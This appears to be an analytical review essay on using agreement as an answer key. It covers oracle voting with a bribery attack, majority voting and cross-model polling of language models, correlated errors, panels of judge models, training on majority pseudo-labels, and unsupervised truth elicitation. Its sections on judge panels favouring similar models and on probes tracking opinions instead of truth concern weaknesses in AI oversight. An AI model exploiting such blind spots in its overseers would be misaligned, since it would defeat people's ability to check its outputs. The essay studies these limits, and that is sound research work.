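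UMA's *Known Issues* describes another weakness of paying people to match the majority. Suppose a briber promises to compensate anyone who votes for the wrong answer and ends up in the minority, and to add a small bonus. Voters now do at least as well by choosing the wrong answer, whichever side wins. If enough of them accept, the wrong answer wins and the briber pays nothing. This wouldn't work if the penalty depended on what had really happened, because the briber would then owe money to everyone who took the bribe.

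UMA's main defence is that its tokens would lose their value if people stopped trusting the votes, so holders have a reason to vote honestly. Most disputes also seem to be routine. Liu and colleagues found that more than half of the challenges they studied arose because somebody had proposed an outcome too early. *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?* (Wen, Zhou and Huang, 2026) tested language models with web access on 259 disputed markets, using information from before the votes. The three best models matched UMA's decisions in 88% to 90% of cases, which suggests that the votes usually follow the public evidence. But the study used those decisions as its answer key, so it counted every disagreement as the model's mistake, and would have marked a model wrong for reading the news about the mineral deal correctly.

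Liu and colleagues propose keeping the votes for routine disputes, but letting anyone who thinks a result is wrong pay a deposit to send it to trusted reviewers. If the reviewers found that the evidence contradicted the vote, they would take tokens from the people who voted for the wrong outcome and use them to compensate the traders who had lost money. Voters would then have to consider what the reviewers would find in the evidence, as well as how others were likely to vote.

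## Polling language models

Polls of language models are much easier to run than polls of people, because researchers don't have to pay for honest answers and repeating a question costs very little. Researchers poll either one model many times (self-consistency) or several models once each (cross-model consensus).

### Where the right answer recurs

Wang, Wei and colleagues introduced the first method in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (2022). They showed a model a few worked examples so that it would write out its reasoning, sampled 40 solutions to each problem, and counted only the final answers.

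Suppose a model is asked how many people are in a cinema with 14 rows of 12 seats if 37 seats are empty. It can reach the correct answer, 131, by several routes, but it might also forget the empty seats and answer 168, add them and answer 205, or multiply wrongly and answer 121. Because the wrong answers differ from one another, 131 can be the most common answer with only 12 of the 40 votes.

On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, Google's PaLM model got 56.5% right when it always picked the most likely next token, and 74.4% right when it sampled several answers and the most common one was used. Voting this way also raised the score of LaMDA, an older Google model that usually got these problems wrong, from 17.1% to 27.7%. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, accuracy keeps rising with more samples, though only slightly after about 40. More samples can raise average accuracy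 over many problems, but they don't help on a problem where the model's most common answer is wrong.

This is probably the best evidence that a model's own outputs can supply a key. The researchers used the real answers only to score the results. The votes also contained information that the model's probabilities did not. Weighting each solution by how likely the model was to write it gave 74.1% accuracy, no better than a simple count, because the model gave right and wrong solutions similar probabilities.

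Voting also helped outside maths. On StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that require several steps of reasoning from general knowledge, PaLM improved from 75.3% to 81.6%. Each question has only one wrong answer, so wrong votes can't be split among several, but voting can still correct occasional slips on questions the model usually gets right. It can't add knowledge the model lacks. A smaller model, UL2, scored 50.4% on working out which way up a coin was after several flips, and 50.5% with voting.

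### A poll with no consistent gain

Denisov-Blanch and colleagues reached a much more pessimistic conclusion. They tested five models on 35 yes-or-no questions from Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a very hard test of expert knowledge, and on 100 questions from each of three other sets. BoolQ asks factual questions, Com2Sense asks whether a described situation makes sense, and Predict-the-Future contains their own forecasting questions. For each question, they compared a model's single answers with five ways of combining 25 of its answers. The table gives the percentage of correct answers at a temperature of 1.0, averaged over the models (the Com2Sense average leaves out the smallest model).

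| | HLE | BoolQ | Com2Sense | Predict-the-Future |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single answer | 20 | 72 | 64 | 51 |
| Majority | 19 | 74 | 46 | 50 |
| Most confident answer | 16 | 72 | 48 | 52 |
| Votes weighted by confidence | 16 | 74 | 46 | 51 |
| Votes weighted by predicted popularity | 19 | 72 | 44 | 49 |
| Surprisingly popular | 19 | 74 | 50 | 50 |

No rule beat a single answer by more than about two points on any set. Pooling all five models didn't produce consistent gains either. The models' stated confidence was a poor guide to whether they were right, and they were better at predicting other models' votes than at identifying the truth.

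These results are weaker evidence against voting than they look, because the models did about as well as a coin toss on the forecasting questions. If each model's answers are no better than chance, voting can't help, even if their errors are completely independent.

The HLE scores are far below the 50% that guessing would give. HLE excludes questions that leading models could answer, and when a model usually gets a yes-or-no question wrong, the majority of its answers will almost always be wrong too. The scores do suggest that models share mistakes, since models whose errors were unrelated to those of the screening models should have scored about 50%. But they are weak evidence of how often voting fails on hard questions that were not selected this way. There are also only 35 questions, so each one is worth nearly three percentage points.

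The only large loss is on Com2Sense, and the numbers there are hard to reconcile. One model, GPT-OSS-20B, was right in 62.5% of its single answers, but its majority answer was right on only 38.9% of the questions. Even if all 25 answers were right on those questions, about 39% of its answers to the others must have been right, which means a typical split of about 15 wrong to 10 right. A second batch of samples should often reverse a majority that narrow. Yet changing the temperature changed the most common answer on Com2Sense in only 1.5% of cases. The paper doesn't explain the drop, and a scoring error seems at least as likely as a real effect of voting.

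On BoolQ, the remaining benchmark, the majority did slightly better than a single answer. Each model's majority score is uncertain by eight to ten points in either direction, so the study could easily have missed a modest benefit.

The researchers also told the models to answer with just "YES" or "NO". They didn't ask for the written reasoning that makes self-consistency work, although some of the models may reason before they reply. Because only two answers are possible, every wrong answer to a question is the same. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues acknowledge this limit, but argue that open-ended answers usually bring in some hidden form of checking.

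They similarly explain the success of repeated sampling in maths and code by saying that a verifier can filter out wrong answers. That is true of some methods. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* examines one that samples until an answer passes a check, such as a set of code tests, and finds that wrong answers which pass the check cap its accuracy. But self-consistency improved PaLM's maths without a verifier. It works when the most common answer is right, which often happens in maths and can also happen elsewhere, as it did on StrategyQA.

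The paper is also inconsistent about the surprisingly popular rule. According to an appendix, the rule brings large gains on HLE but reduces accuracy on BoolQ, while according to the main text, it isn't a reliable guide to the truth. The results for individual models support the main text, since the rule gained less than half a point on average over a simple majority on both sets.

The version for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning has a new title, *Truthfulness Does Not Scale Like Reasoning*. Its lay summary says that polling "usually" does not make models more truthful without a verifier, whereas the original abstract says that it "cannot". The more cautious wording fits the evidence better.

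### How similar the mistakes are

The five models are much weaker than the best current ones. Stronger models make fewer mistakes, which should make a poll more accurate, but their remaining mistakes also seem to be more alike, which could limit the improvement.

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong option when both answered a question wrongly. For 71 models on one set of 14,042 questions, this happened 60% of the time, against the 33% expected if they chose among the three wrong options at random. For 349 models on another set, where most questions had ten options, it happened 42% of the time, against 13% expected at random. Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did pairs of accurate models, even after the researchers controlled for shared companies and designs. Two models from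 different companies, with no publicly known connection, gave the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the questions that both missed.

Some wrong options are more tempting than others, so even people who had never met would sometimes choose the same one. These figures don't prove that the models learned their mistakes from the same texts. The cause matters little for a vote, because a popular wrong answer can win either way.

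Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found a similar trend among 130 models. They needed a measure that allows for accuracy, since two models that are each right 90% of the time will agree on at least 81% of questions even if their mistakes are unrelated. Their score is

(observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement),

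where the expected agreement is that of two independent models with the same accuracies. Suppose two models are each right on 70% of four-option questions. Independent models would both be right on 49% and would choose the same wrong option on another 3%, making 52%. If the two models actually agree on 76%, their score is 0.24/0.48, or 0.5. Goel and colleagues compared each model with others of similar accuracy from different developers, and found higher scores among the more accurate models.

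The measure can give two models a high score just because the same questions are easy for both. If they were right on exactly the same 70% of questions and picked wrong answers independently at random on the rest, they would still agree on 80% and score 0.58. Kim and colleagues avoid this problem by looking only at questions that both models got wrong.

Errors in the answer key could also make models seem to share mistakes, because models that agreed on the right answer would all be marked wrong. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) checked this for questions that ask for rough numerical estimates. An audit flagged 5.5% of the items as possible key errors, but removing them changed the models' average shared error by only about 5%. On three of the study's four sets of questions, the correlation between errors was about 0.9 for two answers from the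 same model and about 0.6 for answers from different models. Using different models therefore makes errors less correlated, but still far from independent.

Correlations between pairs of models can also understate how often a whole group is wrong on the same question. According to *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026), 15 leading models were all wrong on 16 of 480 questions, or about 3%. This was far more than the pairwise correlations predicted, even with only one model from each company. No method of choosing among the models' answers could have got those questions right.

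Denisov-Blanch and colleagues also gave models random strings and asked for random outputs, and different models' outputs were still correlated. There was no right answer, so shared knowledge can't explain this. People have similar habits, such as picking seven when asked for a number from one to ten. The experiment shows that models can agree for reasons unrelated to truth, but it doesn't show how much of their agreement on real questions comes from such habits.

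### Better than a typical model, worse than the best

In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models 305 multiple-choice questions that legal experts had reviewed. The majority answer was right on 84.3% of them, while the best single model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was right on 90.5%. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. The researchers conclude that majority voting doesn't help and that better individual models or access to legal sources are needed.

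Their own figures support voting more than this suggests. The 15 models averaged 74.6%, almost ten points below the majority vote, and only four of them beat the vote. Someone who has no answer key and doesn't know which model is best at Colombian law would do much better taking the majority answer than picking one of these models at random.

Manrique and colleagues also report that at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, and take this to mean that the group "knows" the answers. But each question had four options, and if 15 people guessed at random, at least one would be right 98.7% of the time (1 − 0.75¹⁵). So the figure isn't evidence that the group has hidden knowledge a better voting method could recover. Some of the failures were also due to the questions rather than the models. Several of the hardest questions were ambiguous or depended on a document the models hadn't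 seen, and one had an option that read "thirty percent (10%)".

An equal vote also suited this group badly because its members' scores ranged from 57.7% to 90.5%. *Quantifying Diversity of Thought* (2026) finds that equal weighting works best for models with similar accuracy but different strengths. An unequal pair gained only when one model had between a twelfth and a sixth of the weight. *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026) finds that, in a contest to predict how well new ventures would do, pooling 20 models gave worse predictions than the best model alone. Two strong models that scored 0.74 and 0.71 separately scored 0.77 when combined, but this gain wasn't statistically significant. Choosing models of similar accuracy requires measuring their accuracy, usually on questions with known answers.

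Pooling has a firmer basis when models give probabilities instead of votes. Forecasters often use the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. Suppose an event happens after two models gave it chances of 90% and 50%. Their scores are 0.01 and 0.25, which average 0.13. Their average forecast, 70%, scores 0.09. The improvement always equals the variance of the forecasts, here 0.04. Since variance is never negative, the average forecast never scores worse than the models do on average, whatever the outcome and however correlated their errors are. A majority vote has no such guarantee, since models that each have a 40% chance of being right can form a majority that is almost never right.

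*AIA Forecaster* (2025) uses this argument to explain why averaging its system's independent forecasts did much better than picking one at random. But the argument doesn't guarantee that the average will beat the best forecast. In *ForecastGym* (2026), the average of four models scored 0.219 and the best model 0.217, where lower is better. Prediction market prices scored 0.176, and mixing in the models' forecasts made that score slightly worse.

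*Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026) recounts the best-known result in favour of pooled forecasts, by Philipp Schoenegger and colleagues. They took the median forecast of 12 models and found no statistically significant difference from a crowd of 925 people. The comparison covered only 31 questions, so a fairly large difference could have gone unnoticed.

Forecasting models tend to miss in the same direction. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) measured an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of three models, and cites a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for people. Some of this correlation is unavoidable, since two forecasters who both gave the ideal probability every time would have perfectly correlated errors. A low correlation can simply mean that some forecasters are adding noise.

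Pooling helps most when models err in opposite directions. Talebirad, Parsaee and colleagues (2026), in *Wisdom of the Machines*, asked three models to estimate people's weights, the weights of small objects and the prices of products from photographs. In one of their examples, two models guessed a person's weight too low and the third too high, so the median was closer to the truth than any model's usual guess. Across the three tasks combined, the median had the lowest average relative error, although a single model sometimes did better on an individual task. Sampling one model repeatedly added little, because repetition doesn't remove the model's bias.

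The researchers also report that the median beat 68% of individual guesses. This is less impressive than it sounds, because the middle of three estimates can never be the furthest from the truth. Still, the reduction in error is an advantage, and using the median didn't require knowing which model was best.

### Panels of judge models

Developers often have no answer key for long written answers, so they ask a panel of judge models to mark them. They hope models from different companies will catch one another's mistakes.

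*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven families. In the main test, the models decided whether the second sentence in each of 1,000 pairs followed from the first, contradicted it, or did neither. The average correlation between their errors was 0.39, which made the nine models equivalent to 2.18 independent voters. The panel was right on 72.0% of the pairs, and the best single model on 71.8%. If the models had erred independently, the panel would have been right on about 94%. All nine models were wrong on 51 of the pairs, compared with an expected count of less than one if their errors had been independent.

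The best judge beat the panel by 2.5 to 6.5 points on two other sets of language questions and one set of chatbot replies. Choosing one judge from each family didn't help, and asking the judges to write out their reasoning made their errors more correlated. The Dawid–Skene method lowered accuracy on the main set to 70.7%, as might be expected when it treats shared errors as evidence of competence.

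The answer key for the sentence pairs came from polling 100 people and taking the majority answer, and Kohli deliberately included many pairs on which those people disagreed. If a sentence is ambiguous, nine models can all choose a reasonable reading that a narrow majority of people rejected, which the study counts as nine correlated errors. But such cases can't explain the whole result, because the panel was still worth only 2.67 votes on pairs where at least 80% of people agreed. It was worth 1.99 votes on the chatbot replies, whose key didn't come from that poll.

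An earlier study by Pat Verga and colleagues had found that panels of smaller models outperformed a single large judge. Kohli argues that the two results are compatible because the earlier study compared panels with a typical judge, not the best one. Kohli's own figures support this. The nine judges averaged about 67.5% on the main set, so the panel beat its average member by 4.5 points. On the other three sets, where the best judge did beat the panel, identifying that judge would have required an answer key.

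Agreement within a panel is still informative. When all nine judges agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, compared with 63.1% when at least one dissented. On these figures, disagreement is a much better warning of mistakes than agreement, which Denisov-Blanch and colleagues suggest treating as a warning sign of shared mistakes. A developer with limited time should check the disputed items first, then a sample of the unanimous ones, since about one in eleven of those is wrong.

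Adding more judges of the same kind won't remove those errors. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) shows that the ceiling on the effective number of votes applies to judge models too, and measures the correlation using items with trusted labels. Han (2026), in *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses*, finds a similar limit for repeated checks by models with the same blind spots.

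Judges also tend to favour models that resemble them. When Goel and colleagues asked nine judges to mark free-text answers without a key, every judge gave higher marks to models more similar to itself, even after allowing for accuracy. One judge from the Qwen family marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a larger Llama model's. On a multiple-choice version of the same questions, the Qwen model was right 41% of the time and the Llama model 51%.

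Kim and colleagues explain how this can happen without favouritism. They used one model's answers as the key for marking others. This key gave credit for wrong answers that matched it, which raised the scores of weaker models, and no credit for right answers that differed from it, which lowered the scores of better ones. A majority key has the same fault. If an examiner used the 15 models' majority answers to mark the Colombian law questions, a lawyer who got every question right would score 84.3%, and a model that always gave the majority answer would score 100%.

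## Training a model on its own agreement or coherence

Taking a vote among a model's answers does not change the model, but training it on the majority answers makes it more likely to give them again. This helps only where the majority is right, and the training does not check whether it is.

### Rewarding the most common answer

In 2025 Yuxin Zuo and colleagues introduced test-time reinforcement learning, which trains a model on the test questions themselves without using their answers. Lin, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, ran it as follows:

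1. The model writes 64 solutions to a problem.
2. A program extracts the final answers and makes the most common one the pseudo-label, which the training treats as correct.
3. Each solution gets a reward of 1 if its answer matches the pseudo-label, and 0 otherwise.
4. The training procedure uses 32 of the solutions to adjust the model, so that rewarded solutions become more likely.
5. The adjusted model writes 64 new solutions, and the loop repeats.

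The gains can be very large. Qwen3-4B, a small model from Alibaba, improved from 1.8% to 33.3% on AIME 2025, a competition for strong maths students at American schools, and from 52.9% to 89.1% on MATH-500, a broader set of competition problems.

Training a model on its own majority answers sometimes works nearly as well as training it on the true answers. *TRUER* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared the two methods. On MATH-500, a small maths model rose from 21.9% to 69.6% with majority answers and to 70.9% with true answers, so majority voting achieved about 97% of the gain from true answers. On the harder AIME 2024, Qwen3-1.7B rose from 14.0% to 20.2% with majority answers and to 24.7% with true answers, so voting achieved only 58% of the gain.

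The method also works outside maths. In *TTVS* (Bai, Li and colleagues, 2026), it raised Qwen3-4B's score on the GPQA science questions from 26.3% to 43.0%, and the larger Qwen3-8B's from 48.0% to 53.0%.

### Better scores from wrong labels

Some of these gains probably have little to do with learning the right answers. *Beyond Majority Voting* measured Qwen3-1.7B at 11.5% on AIME 2025 and Qwen3-8B at 20.7%, so the 4B model's 1.8% seems too low to reflect its ability. Lin and colleagues cut off solutions after 3,072 tokens, and a model that hasn't reached its final answer by then scores nothing. Training quickly teaches the model to finish within the limit, because an unfinished solution can't match the pseudo-label and gets no reward. The 1.7B and 8B models gained only 7.7 and 6.7 points from the same kind of training.

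GPQA questions have four options, so guessing would give 25%, but Qwen3-1.7B scored 13.1% before training and 22.2% after it. Many of its replies probably had no answer that the scoring program could read.

An experiment in *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Liao, Röhrich and colleagues, 2026) shows that a better score is weak evidence that the training labels were right. When a small maths model was trained on AIME 2024 alone, its score on MATH-500 doubled, from 32.7% to 65.5%. Training on MATH-500 itself produced a score only a little higher, 73.0%. But before training, the majority answer from 16 attempts was right on just 19.2% of the AIME questions, so about four in five of the labels were probably wrong when training began.

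Wrong labels can do less harm than one would expect, because most of the rewards they produce can still be correct. Suppose that none of a model's 32 answers to a problem is right. The most common answer, which becomes the label, has five votes, and the other 27 answers are all different. The five are wrongly rewarded, but the other 27 get 0, as they would from the true key, so 84% of the rewards are correct. Zuo and colleagues called this a "lucky hit".

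When many solutions share the same wrong answer, most of the rewards can be wrong. In an example from Shen and colleagues, 18 of 32 solutions share a wrong answer, 10 are right, and four are wrong in other ways. Only the last four get the correct reward. The usual training procedure subtracts the problem's average reward (18/32, or about 0.56) from each reward and divides by the standard deviation (about 0.50). Each of the 18 wrong solutions then scores +0.88, which makes it more likely, and each of the 10 right ones scores −1.13, which makes it less likely. The wrong answer will probably become more common with each round of sampling. If all 32 solutions eventually agree, every reward equals the average, so every score is zero and the problem no longer changes the model.

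### What more samples can fix

Wang and colleagues split the errors in pseudo-labels into two kinds. In the first, sampling noise leads the votes to favour an answer other than the population majority, which is the answer that would win with unlimited samples. In the second, the population majority is itself wrong.

Their bounds on majority voting show that extra samples remove sampling noise exponentially fast, but make a wrong population majority more certain to win. The share of wrong labels therefore approaches the share of questions with a wrong population majority, as with Dietrich and Spiekermann's easy and hard problems. Training on more questions of the same kind doesn't help, since about the same share of the new labels will be wrong.

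The proof covers questions with two possible answers and treats each round of training separately. In practice, each round changes the model and therefore the population majority. That could in principle correct some errors, but as Shen and colleagues' example shows, the rewards favour whichever answer is already most common.

A developer can limit the effect of sampling noise without an answer key, because close votes are the most likely to change if the model is sampled again. Wang and colleagues made training more cautious on problems with close votes, and matched or beat the best competing method in 24 of 30 tests. They did not try to correct cases where a wrong answer would win even with unlimited samples, which they say generally can't be identified without outside supervision.

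### Following single problems

An average score can rise while a model gets worse at some problems. To measure how often this happens, Lin and colleagues followed individual problems through training, using the real answers only for tracking. Across three models, the models could reliably solve 44.5% of the problems from the start. They newly learned only 0.7%, and 21.6% were "degraded". Lin and colleagues conclude that the method mostly makes a model more consistent on problems it could already solve.

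The results depended heavily on the model. Llama-3.2-3B, the weakest of the three, degraded on 53.8% of MATH-500 problems and learned 0.2%. Qwen2.5-7B degraded on 13.8% and learned 0.6%, and Qwen3-4B degraded on 0.8% and learned 0.4%. When a model usually gets a problem right, its majority answer will be right, and training then reinforces that answer.

The comparison between 21.6% and 0.7% is less damning than it looks because the two categories have very different thresholds. A problem counted as learned only if the model went from under 15% right to at least 50%. A problem counted as degraded if the model started at 50% or more and fell by over 20 percentage points, so the model could still be right most of the time. A problem that went from 20% to 100% counted as "no significant change". The starting figure was an average over the first three checkpoints, so any learning before then counted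 as existing ability.

The figures for Llama are also hard to reconcile. Its accuracy on degraded problems fell by an average of 63 points. If 53.8% of problems degraded, its overall accuracy should have dropped by about 34 points, since no other category improved enough to offset the loss. But its reported MATH-500 score rose from 43.9% to 52.1%. At least one of these numbers probably doesn't measure what it appears to, so I trust the direction of the finding more than its size.

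Among the MATH-500 problems that Llama ended up failing, the right answer won about 58% of the votes early in training but almost none by the last third. Training moved the model away from right answers it had already produced. Before that happened, the winning answer tended to change from one round to the next, which a developer can see without an answer key.

Lin and colleagues used this as a warning signal. They reduced rewards while the winning answer kept changing, gave small rewards to answers with substantial minority support, and often skipped problems where a contested vote had settled. Qwen2.5-7B scored 24.1% on AIME 2025 with this method, compared with 15.6% with ordinary test-time training. But the signal can't help when a wrong answer leads by a wide margin from the start. The researchers also warn that the settings may need adjusting for each set of problems, and they used an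 answer key to score the settings they compared.

### Giving verified answers more votes

Liao and colleagues kept the voting but added a check. A second language model turns each solution into a short program. If running the program gives the same answer as the solution, that solution counts as several votes, typically five. In the example with 18 wrong solutions and 10 right ones, suppose four of the right ones and one of the wrong ones pass the check. The right answer then wins by 26 votes (6 + 20) to 22 (17 + 5).

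This beat plain voting in all 15 combinations of model and question set. On AIME 2024, Qwen3-4B scored 40.0%, up from 36.4% with plain voting, and the small maths model scored 20.8%, up from 15.8%. AIME 2024 has only 30 questions, so these gains amount to one or two questions each, although the scores are averages over 16 runs.

The difference was much larger on logic puzzles about knights, who always tell the truth, and knaves, who always lie. A small model solved 52.1% of them before training. Training on its own majority answers lowered this to 48.6%, while training with a logic solver checking its answers raised it to 78.5%. The solver checks whether a proposed solution fits the puzzle's statements, regardless of how often the model proposed it.

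In the maths experiments, the check was only partly external. The computer does the arithmetic correctly, but a language model decides what arithmetic to ask for, and its verdicts on the small maths model's solutions were right only 73.2% of the time. Because of these errors, Liao and colleagues gave verified answers extra votes. Discarding the unverified answers worked less well. When a very weak model wrote the programs, the labels were less stable than under plain voting. Running the code still helped. When a second model judged the solutions without running code, the maths model scored 18.3% on AIME, halfway between its scores with plain voting and with the full method.

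Shen and colleagues took another route and trained the checker on problems with known answers, which also corrected many of the wrong rewards.

### Looking for truth inside the model

The methods so far use only what a model writes. A language model also computes thousands of internal numbers, called activations, as it reads a sentence, and these might record whether a statement is true even when the model's answer is wrong. In 2022 Collin Burns and colleagues proposed contrast-consistent search, a way to look for this record without an answer key.

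They used the fact that a statement and its denial can't both be true. Take the question "Is Canberra the capital of Australia?" and make two versions, one followed by "Yes" and the other by "No". The model reads both, and a simple formula called a probe turns each set of activations into a probability that the text is true. Call these p⁺ and p⁻. The search adjusts the probe to make

(p⁺ − (1 − p⁻))² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

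as small as possible over many questions. The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. The second is zero when one of them is 0, which stops the probe from answering 50% to everything. Before the search, the researchers subtract the average activations of all the "Yes" versions from each "Yes" version, and do the same for "No", so that the probe can't simply detect which word came last.

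In 2023 Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues proved that a probe can also get a perfect score by tracking any yes-or-no property of the questions, even one unrelated to truth. For example, let h be 1 if the question mentions a city and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose a probe gives p⁺ = h and p⁻ = 1 − h. The first term is (h − h)² = 0. One of the two probabilities is always 0, so the second term is 0 too. This probe scores as well as one that detects truth perfectly, though it has learned nothing about capitals.

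The proof doesn't show that the search will find such a property, since a simple probe can detect only what the activations represent in a simple way. But Farquhar and colleagues also ran experiments, and *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes the results. When a prompt included a character's opinion, the probe could end up detecting whether a statement agreed with that character.

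Even a successful probe sorts statements into two groups without showing which group is true, the same reversed-key problem that Batchelder and Romney found in people's answers. Researchers testing the method usually try both ways of labeling the groups and report the better score, but they need the true labels to calculate it.

### Internal Coherence Maximization

*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner and colleagues, 2025) presents Internal Coherence Maximization, a method that looks for a whole set of labels that make sense together, rather than only requiring each statement to be consistent with its denial. It has the most impressive results so far of any method for drawing an answer key out of a model, if that can be done at all.

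It starts with a pretrained model, one that has learned to predict text but that nobody has yet trained as an assistant. Each item is a claim, such as a proposed solution to a maths problem, and the method must label it true or false. A set of labels gets the score

U = α × (mutual predictability) − (number of contradictions),

where α sets the balance between the two parts.

To measure mutual predictability, the researchers hide one claim's label, show the model all the other claims with their labels, and record the probability it gives to the hidden label. They do this for every claim and add up the logarithms of the probabilities. The sum is high when the labels follow a pattern that the model can continue.

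Labelling everything "true" would also make the labels very predictable, so the second part of the score counts contradictions. It finds them with simple rules, such as that two different answers to the same sum can't both be right.

One of the paper's examples has four claims:

- Lying is more harmless than honesty.
- Honesty is more harmless than lying.
- Cheating on software tests is more harmless than writing correct code.
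- Writing correct code is more harmless than cheating on software tests.

There are 16 ways to label the four claims as true or false. Exactly one claim in each pair must be true, which leaves four ways. Two of these are mixed. In one, honesty and cheating are harmless, and in the other, lying and correct code are. A model would have difficulty predicting one pair's labels from the other's. The remaining two are opposites. In the first, honesty and correct code are harmless, and in the second, lying and cheating are. Both follow a clear pattern, but the model has learned what "harmless" means from its training text, so it gives the first a higher probability. Contrast-consistent search had no such way to choose between an answer key and its reverse.

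Real sets have thousands of claims, far too many to try every labelling, so the method searches step by step:

1. It gives random labels to a few claims, usually eight.
2. It picks another claim, or returns to one it has already labelled, and gives it the label the model finds most likely in view of the others.
3. If this creates a contradiction, it tries the consistent combinations and keeps the one with the best score.
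4. If the total score U has gone up, it keeps the change. If U has gone down, it sometimes keeps the change anyway, to avoid getting stuck, but less and less often as the search goes on.

The developer then trains the model on the finished labels. Because the search can return to earlier claims, it can still work after a bad start. When Wen and colleagues made all the initial labels wrong, accuracy fell only moderately.

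They compared the trained models with models trained on existing labels. The table gives the percentage of new claims that each labelled correctly.

| | Coherence labels | Existing labels |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (is this maths solution right?) | 77.0 | 78.1 |
| TruthfulQA (is this answer true or a common misconception?) | 90.9 | 92.0 |
| Blog posts (which author is a man?) | 79.7 | 80.5 |
| Alpaca (which reply is more helpful and harmless?) | 68.0 | 65.5 |

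The existing labels were correct on the first three tasks. On Alpaca, they came from people who each judged a reply once, and the test key was the majority view of four people.

Five people who tried to judge bloggers' gender from their posts were right only 60% of the time, so an answer key made from those judgements would have limited the model's accuracy. The researchers could tell that the model did better than the five people because the bloggers had stated their own gender. On the other three tasks, contrast-consistent search scored between 53% and 67%.

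Wen and colleagues write that they first thought the results were too good to be true. They removed the true labels from their files and ran the method again. One of them also reproduced the findings with separate code and a different model.

They also tried the method on a much larger scale. They used coherence labels for 5,000 pairs of replies to train a reward model, which scores replies, and then used that model to train an assistant based on Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet. On average, the assistant did as well as one trained with human labels, though it was better at chat and safety and worse at maths and code. However, another Anthropic reward model did the scoring, and Goel and colleagues found that judge models can favour models that resemble them, so this comparison is weaker evidence than the tests with an answer key.

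### Where the knowledge comes from

*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026), a theoretical defence of such methods, argues that the answer key's information about the world comes from the model's training text. Training for coherence makes what the model has already learned from that text more consistent. The paper considers the objection that a conspiracy theory can be perfectly coherent, and replies that most false but coherent systems contradict the training text, so a model will rate them as less coherent than the truth.

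I think this is right for most of what a model has read about. People wrote down the results of sums, measurements and trials, so a model that has absorbed them is relying on more than its own coherence. But the defence works only as far as the text is correct. Where most authors made the same mistake, the mistake will fit the text better than the correct answer does.

The tests were also less demanding of the method than they might seem. *Eliciting Base Models with Simple Unsupervised Techniques* (Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues, 2026) reports that prompting a model with randomly labelled examples closed between 53% and 93% of the gap between using no examples and using many correctly labelled ones. On Alpaca, a single randomly labelled example brought the model within one percentage point of the best result. The examples mostly showed the model what kind of question it was answering, and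 correct labels added little.

With about 2,000 training examples, a simple procedure closed 83% to 100% of the gap to training on true labels, which suggests that matching true labels isn't very hard at that size. The procedure prompts the model for labels, removes contradictions, puts those labels into the next prompt and repeats. With about 30,000 examples, models trained on true labels improved by roughly ten more points, while the simple methods gained less or nothing, and some fell to near chance. Shrivastava and colleagues did not test Internal Coherence Maximization itself at the larger size.

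They also had trouble reproducing it. With the same settings as Wen and colleagues, the accuracy of the labels on Alpaca rose to about 75% and then fell to about 46% before the search had finished 256 claims. Someone with an answer key could have stopped the search at 75%, but wouldn't have needed the method.

On TruthfulQA, the rule against contradictions leaked some of the correct labels. According to Shrivastava and colleagues, it forced two answers to share a label whenever their *true* labels matched. For example, four answers name London, Rome, Moscow and Saint Petersburg as the biggest European city that doesn't host a national government, and the rule required all four to be labeled true or all four false. They can't all be true, so the rule almost reveals that all four are false. Wen and colleagues had found that results on TruthfulQA were only moderately worse without any such rule,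 so the leak can't explain most of the success, but the score of 90.9% is probably too high.

### When something else is more noticeable than truth

Wen and colleagues designed one task to make their method fail. They defined the better of two poems as the one that mentioned the sun, then used the method to label which poem was better. The labels were no more accurate than chance, because the model could not have learned this preference from its training data.

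That failure is easy to accept, since no one would expect the model to know. A failure is more worrying when the model could tell which claims are true but labels them by some other property. Canavan and colleagues tested whether this happens with several methods, including contrast-consistent search. Because Internal Coherence Maximization is slow, they used the repeated prompting method in its place.

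In one test, the model had to choose the correct one of two maths solutions. When the researchers picked a solution at random and added a character who agreed with it, the accuracy of most methods fell by more than ten points. Adding extra punctuation to a random solution usually lowered accuracy by less than five points, and changing its tense usually lowered it by less than two. The researchers suggest that a person's opinion stands out to the model much more than grammar does.

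Another test used political statements that fact-checkers had rated, chosen so that their accuracy was unrelated to whether they leaned left or right. The prompt asked whether each statement was factually correct. All the methods, except some that combined many probes, produced labels that matched the statements' political leaning better than their accuracy. The methods' labels also matched political leaning when the prompt asked for it. Whatever stood out most in the statements influenced the labels much more than the question did.

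Canavan and colleagues also mixed maths solutions with political opinions that have no agreed answer. A good method would have been confident about the maths and unsure about the politics. The methods had about the same confidence in both.

The researchers found these failures because they had the true labels. A user who asks a model to label statements nobody has checked will see a consistent set of labels whether or not the method has failed. Combining several methods helped with some of the problems but didn't reliably solve any.

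### What is true and what people believe

Truth may be hardest to separate from what people think is true. A pretrained model learns by predicting what people write, so it needs to represent their beliefs well, including the false ones. That representation could pass every test in this section.

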